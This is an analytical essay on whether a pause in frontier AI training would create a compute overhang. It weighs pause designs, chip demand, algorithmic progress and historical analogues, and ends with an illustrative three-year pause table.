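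yams wanted people to do that sort of calculation for a definite proposal. In yams's view, opponents of a pause were using the overhang as a knockdown argument when it should have been a check on the design, and they got away with it because supporters often had no concrete proposal to defend.

A commenter then described a case in which the overhang might matter. Governments pause only after AI has put huge numbers of people out of work, and by then it can almost automate AI research. Algorithmic research remains legal, so somebody soon finds a way to build the dangerous system with the computing power that the rules still permit. yams replied that anybody who raised this scenario as a general objection to pausing should believe four things:

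- Mass unemployment is by far the most likely cause of a pause.
- An AI that causes so much unemployment is very close to automating AI research.
- Enough time passes between the start of the pause and the big algorithmic advances for the stock of chips to grow.
- Too little time passes for safety research to make meaningful progress first.

yams thought it unlikely that all four were true. The commenter found the first two "pretty likely" and was much less confident about the others. yams disputed those two as well. A frightening accident could create support for a pause before jobs disappeared. yams also thought that companies could already automate more than 30 percent of work in rich countries if the costs worked out, and that this had been so since about GPT-4 without any explosion in AI research. The commenter put the share that GPT-4 could automate at 1 percent at most, because it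 was too unreliable.

These conditions apply to the commenter's scenario but not to every version of the overhang argument. Altman's and Christiano's don't depend on unemployment. The danger is also different, because in this scenario better algorithms defeat the pause while it is still in force. yams gave the example of a rule that limits the computation in a training run, followed by advances that cut the amount needed a hundredfold. If the amount needed fell by a factor of 3.5 each year, that would take about three years and eight months.

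### When a leaky pause counts as a failure

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument for racing ahead. The version they answer is that if the smartest AIs always needed most of the world's computing power to run, nobody could suddenly run thousands of them at high speed, and people would have time to adapt.

They reply that intelligence probably has thresholds. Human intelligence evolved gradually from chimpanzee level, but far too fast for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that took up a large share of the world's chips might be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and thousands of fast AIs could soon follow. They see a lot of room for improvement, because a human body runs on about 100 watts while a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city. Even without thresholds, they doubt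 that confronting people with ever smarter AIs as fast as possible would teach them how to make AIs care about what their designers want.

If they are right about thresholds, short timelines lose most of the benefit that Altman claimed for them. But they say little about how a limited pause would turn out. Better algorithms would also make any chips that accumulated during the pause more dangerous. They add that Altman showed his argument was hollow when he later hurried to build far more computing hardware. That is a fair complaint about Altman, though somebody else could make the same argument sincerely.

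A commenter on Bostrom's 2026 paper called his overhang scenario, in which the pause is limited, "a failed Pause". In the commenter's view, a successful pause would prevent further progress in chips and algorithms and make such progress taboo, and governments would lift it only when the world agreed. The commenter also thought that controlling large data centres was currently no harder than controlling nuclear material.

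This is a reasonable account of what a pause should aim for. But Bostrom was listing ways real attempts could go wrong, and an attempt that falls short can still leave an overhang, whatever one calls it. The commenter also allowed that the world might agree to lift a pause because it had decided to take the risk, without having solved the safety problem, and in that case a stockpile would be very dangerous.

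### Designs that restrict research as well as training

Several recent proposals cover more than the largest training runs. To slow algorithmic progress, felipecalerof would cap the total computing power that AI companies use for research and development, with a limit on individual training runs only as a backstop.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to making AI more capable. They write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The capped share includes training, experiments on algorithms and data, and any internal use of models that helps with this work. Companies would log what their chips do, publish the totals and let an independent auditor check them. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which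 AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

Companies would still accumulate chips under this plan, because it limits how they use chips, not how many they own. Most of the chips would be used to serve customers or do safety work, and a company could move them back to capabilities research once the cap ended. In Larsen and Dean's example of a disclosure, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capabilities research. If that company went down to 15 percent and later returned to 64, its capabilities research would suddenly have a little over four times as much computing power.

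That jump is much smaller than the one after a fixed limit on training runs, and it doesn't grow as the cap lasts longer. If the stock of chips grew by a factor of 3.55 a year, the gap under a fixed limit would reach a factor of 45 after three years. Under a cap on the share, the permitted amount grows with the company's stock, so the gap stays at a factor of about four. But the cap delays the company for only a limited time. At the same growth rate, the company would be back to its original amount of capabilities computing after about fourteen months, even with the cap still in force.

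Larsen and Dean say that a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to set up something more durable. One of the two regimes they suggest is an international agreement drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. The November 2025 draft would limit the scale of training, ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and have countries track AI chips and verify their use. Of these designs, it comes closest to the pause that Bostrom's critic had in mind. Tracking chips doesn't by itself stop their number from growing, so a compute overhang could still build up. But an effective ban on research would leave developers with far fewer new methods to apply to those chips.

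The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a different approach, in which companies could automate AI research only with models that had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Companies would then always have stronger models that they were not allowed to use for research, which is itself an overhang. But that overhang would stay at about nine months of progress however long the rule lasted.

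All of these plans depend on restraining research. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, favours building the capacity to slow AI development. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he points out that algorithmic research is harder to monitor, verify and prevent than access to computing power. As algorithms improve, any chips that escape the restrictions can do more, at least for people who can get the newest methods. If algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, 1,000 hidden chips could after three years do work that would have taken 43,000 at the start.

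Carlsmith thinks this could limit how long a pause lasts, especially between countries that don't trust each other. He also counts overhangs among the ways restraint could do harm. A government that wants to avoid a large rebound therefore has to control the input it can monitor least well. If it controls only chips, it can shrink the compute overhang, but methods will keep improving and will be ready for use when the restrictions end.

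## Evidence on how fast development would catch up

Nobody has paused frontier AI training for years and then resumed it, so all the evidence on how fast development would catch up is indirect. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* starts from two simplified models. In the catch-up model, an underlying curve keeps rising even if developers train nothing, and they jump back to it as soon as the rules allow. In the resume model, progress continues at its old rate from where it stopped, so a three-year pause leaves AI permanently three years behind. Only the catch-up model produces an overhang. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

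One way to choose between them is to imagine a developer in 2018 with enough chips for a training run the size of GPT-4's. If the result would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, computing power was most of what developers lacked, and a stockpile of chips would bring a fast rebound after a pause. If it would have been much worse, developers also lacked something else that they gained in the years in between.

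AI Impacts thinks developers did need some of those years, because they learn from each training run. A run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the same developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though nobody knows how much better. Better models also lead to further progress by bringing in revenue and investment, attracting researchers, generating useful data and speeding up research, and a pause interrupts all of this.

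The argument about learning applies to any pause on large training runs. The one about revenue is weaker if companies can keep selling their existing models. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its total computing costs, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. It could keep buying chips as long as its customers stayed, but they might not stay at current prices. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models anyone can download were only about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, so they might soon catch up if the leaders had to stop.

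A jump also requires the restriction to end suddenly, or somebody to evade it. A law might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might drop it after a rival country's breakthrough. AI Impacts suggests gradually raising the ceiling or requiring safety tests for each large training run, rather than setting a fixed ceiling with an end date. If the ceiling rises slowly enough, developers can't use the whole stockpile at once.

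### Overhangs in other technologies

For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger went through several hundred graphs in search of technologies that had followed a clear trend, paused, and then grown rapidly back to the trend. He counted a case as an overhang only if the pause had an outside cause and the later growth came from an input that had kept improving. He found no clear case.

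The closest example of catch-up after a pause was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it didn't rise significantly until 1963. The Second World War had shifted industry to other work, but during the pause engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't readily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963, a jet-powered car broke the record. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, came close to its old trend and stalled again.

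Fibre-optic cables fit the pattern better on a graph, but that pause had a technical cause, because one new generation of cable needed three changes at once and most had needed only one. Americans drank less after Prohibition, the ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, than before it. That doesn't suggest a sudden fall in costs, but Heninger could find no data on the costs themselves. A reader proposed warships, which treaties had limited between the world wars. Heninger found figures that seemed to show an overhang for the US Navy, then learned that they were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten.

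This is weak evidence against a rebound. Outside events rarely halt a technology for years, so there were few chances for an overhang to appear, and Heninger doesn't count how many such pauses ended without one. The one partial case also resembles what RobertM's critics expect. Jet engines kept improving because aircraft makers wanted them, and racing cars were a negligible part of the market. Demand for inference could similarly keep chips improving under a cap on training runs.

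Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. One is RobertM's point about weaker demand for the input. Another is that investors and students lose interest in a field once governments have banned it, and talent is slow to return. He also argues that governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1975, for example, strict guidelines replaced a year-old ban on experiments with recombinant DNA. Keeping some restrictions makes a sudden rebound less likely, but this doesn't help predict how fast progress would rebound if a government lifted them all at once. Heninger guesses that AI progress would resume at a similar or slower rate.

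A 2023 comment replying to Christiano described unpublished work at AI Impacts on a related question, whether progress slows after an unusually large advance. If progress follows an underlying trend, it should slow after such an advance until the trend catches up. If advances arrive at random and add up, a large one should not affect later progress. In data on AI and other technologies, large advances seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress.

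That fits the resume model and counts against Christiano's view that faster progress now means slower progress later. But the researchers looked at jumps, and a pause may not work like a jump in reverse. They also had a small dataset and did no rigorous statistics. The commenter still thought Christiano was probably right.

### Where the demand for chips comes from

RobertM's claim that chipmakers depend on AI is easier to defend now than in 2023. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93 percent of it from data centres (Xinhua, "Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth", November 2026). Video games, which Logan had offered as an independent source of demand, can account for at most the remaining 7 percent or so.

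But most of the demand doesn't come from training the newest models. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The group says the rest probably went to smaller developers, people running downloadable models, and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

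Final training runs are also a small part of what a leading developer spends on computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. According to press reports that Epoch AI collected, OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference. Final runs therefore took about 7 percent of the combined total, and research and development took nearly three-quarters.

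If all five developers divided their computing in this way, their final runs would use less than 4 percent of the world's AI capacity, and all their research and development would use less than 37 percent. These figures are rough because they apply one company's 2024 budget to five companies in 2025. Still, a cap on final runs alone would directly remove very little demand for chips, while a cap on all research to make AI more capable could remove a lot.

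RobertM's argument therefore depends on an indirect effect, in which investors buy fewer chips because they no longer expect better models. There is some evidence that expectations matter this much. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But RobertM also took the chip shortage of 2023 as strong evidence against a sharp jump after a pause, and the sixfold growth during that year weakens this argument.

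How quickly spending fell would depend on who was paying. OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 (The Information, 2026, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*), so it needs outside money and would suffer if investors lost interest. Anthropic has more revenue to draw on and less freedom to cut spending. It plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing, according to its filing for a stock market listing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Its contracts oblige it to pay billions even if its customers leave (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). This supports RussellThor's expectation that existing commitments would keep hardware spending up for a few years.

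Demand for inference looks strong enough to sustain much of the market, though it may be softening. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply, and in November its *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply. But The Information has reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

Chips that companies buy for inference aren't always in the right place for training. Very large training runs are easier with many chips at one site. Epoch AI reports that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Under a cap, companies would have less reason to build such sites and might have to build or connect them after the cap ended, which would slow the catch-up.

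The first strong model trained after a pause could run as a very large number of copies. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Better methods without bigger runs

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that better algorithms contribute a factor of about 3.5 a year. Epoch AI gives far higher figures for the fall in the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance, from 9 to 900 times a year depending on the level. Those figures don't include the cost of training a model, which a developer catching up after a pause would also have to pay.

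Much of this progress would probably continue under a cap on the largest training runs. About 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, synthetic data and other work outside the final training runs. A cap might cover some of the larger experiments, but many could continue.

OpenAI has also made a big gain without a bigger training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5, in which the model learns from text, and $2 million on post-training, which refines the result. With newer post-training methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could give the same overall performance. This probably let OpenAI train GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 and still beat it at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

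felipecalerof's point that many methods work only at scale still holds, but it matters less now that frontier models are large enough for reasoning methods. Researchers under a cap could keep refining those methods. They couldn't discover methods that need a still larger model, and nobody knows how many of those there are. The savings in Epoch AI's example also came with a growing need for computing power to run experiments, so a cap on research computing would slow algorithms more than a cap on final runs.

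After a pause, developers wouldn't have to repeat the experiments they had done during it. Epoch AI similarly argues that if most of the cost of a frontier model is exploration, a competitor that learns what works can copy the result for a fraction of the price. Developers would still have to check that the methods they found during the pause worked in much larger runs.

AI systems might speed up that checking. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson found that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use was recently doubling roughly every month. More usage doesn't necessarily mean more useful research, but during a pause on training, researchers would still have these tools and would have more chips to run them on.

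### What time horizons show about the late period

The evaluator METR measures AI progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks it completes half the time. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

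A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. At that rate, a late period of two years would span a hundredfold increase, for example from tasks that take a person a week to tasks that take two years. If the stretch that matters for alignment covers only a tenfold increase, it lasts one year, so there is less time for a rebound to cut.

Nobody knows which time horizon marks the start of the late period or which marks superintelligence, so the measure can't be used to predict how long that period will last. METR's tasks are also largely software tasks, and a model that succeeds half the time may be too unreliable to run a research programme. Developers were gaining chips, money and better methods while METR measured the trend, so it doesn't show what would happen if they got several years' worth of chips and methods at once.

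### A three-year pause with three different scopes

As an illustration and not a forecast, if governments halted the training of new frontier models for three years and the rates above held, the unused capability at the end would be the increase in chips multiplied by the increase in what algorithms can do with them.

If demand holds up, the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, which comes to about 16-fold and 43-fold over the pause. In the case where demand is weaker, spending on chips stays flat and algorithmic research proceeds at half speed. The stock of chips still grows about fourfold, and algorithms improve about 6.5-fold. The stock grows because companies keep buying chips and, by Epoch AI's estimate, each dollar buys about 30 percent more computing power every year.

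The table also converts each stock into months of progress at the normal rate.

| What the pause covers | Demand holds up | Demand weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs only | 670 times (36 months) | 27 times (18 months) |
| Training runs and new chips | 43 times (21 months) | 6.5 times (10 months) |
| Training runs, new chips and algorithmic research | 2.6 times (5 months) | 1.6 times (3 months) |

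If governments halt only the largest training runs and demand holds up, all 36 months of progress accumulate, and an instant rebound would cancel the whole delay. If demand weakens, half of the delay would remain even after an instant rebound. These figures assume that nobody trains a new frontier model during the pause. If a cap allowed new runs of the old size, developers could use better methods as they found them, and AI would keep improving during the pause. The unused progress at the end would then consist mostly of additional chips, with 16 times as many chips as before if demand held up, or 4 times as many if it weakened.

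If governments also stop the production of new AI chips, demand matters only through its effect on research. The factor of 43 is probably too high in this case, because researchers and paying customers would compete for a fixed number of chips.

A perfectly enforced halt to all three would build up no overhang. The table assumes that a quarter of the usual research continues in secret or through loopholes, or half that amount if demand is weak.

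Catch-up time depends on how long each training run takes and how much larger it is than the last, as well as on these stocks. Suppose each run, including the time to learn from it, takes six months. To use the 16-fold increase in chips, developers who make each run up to ten times as large as the last need two runs, which take a year. If they only double the size each time, they need four runs, which take two years. With a two-year late period, a two-year catch-up doesn't shorten it. A one-year catch-up shortens it by a year, which makes this pause a net loss if a late month is worth more than three earlier ones.

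Governments could also slow the rebound by lifting the cap in stages. Suppose they let the largest runs grow fivefold a year, about as fast as Epoch AI estimates they have grown since 2020, while the supply of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. Developers would need about four years to use up the 16-fold stock of chips. However, they could apply their new methods to the permitted runs straight away.
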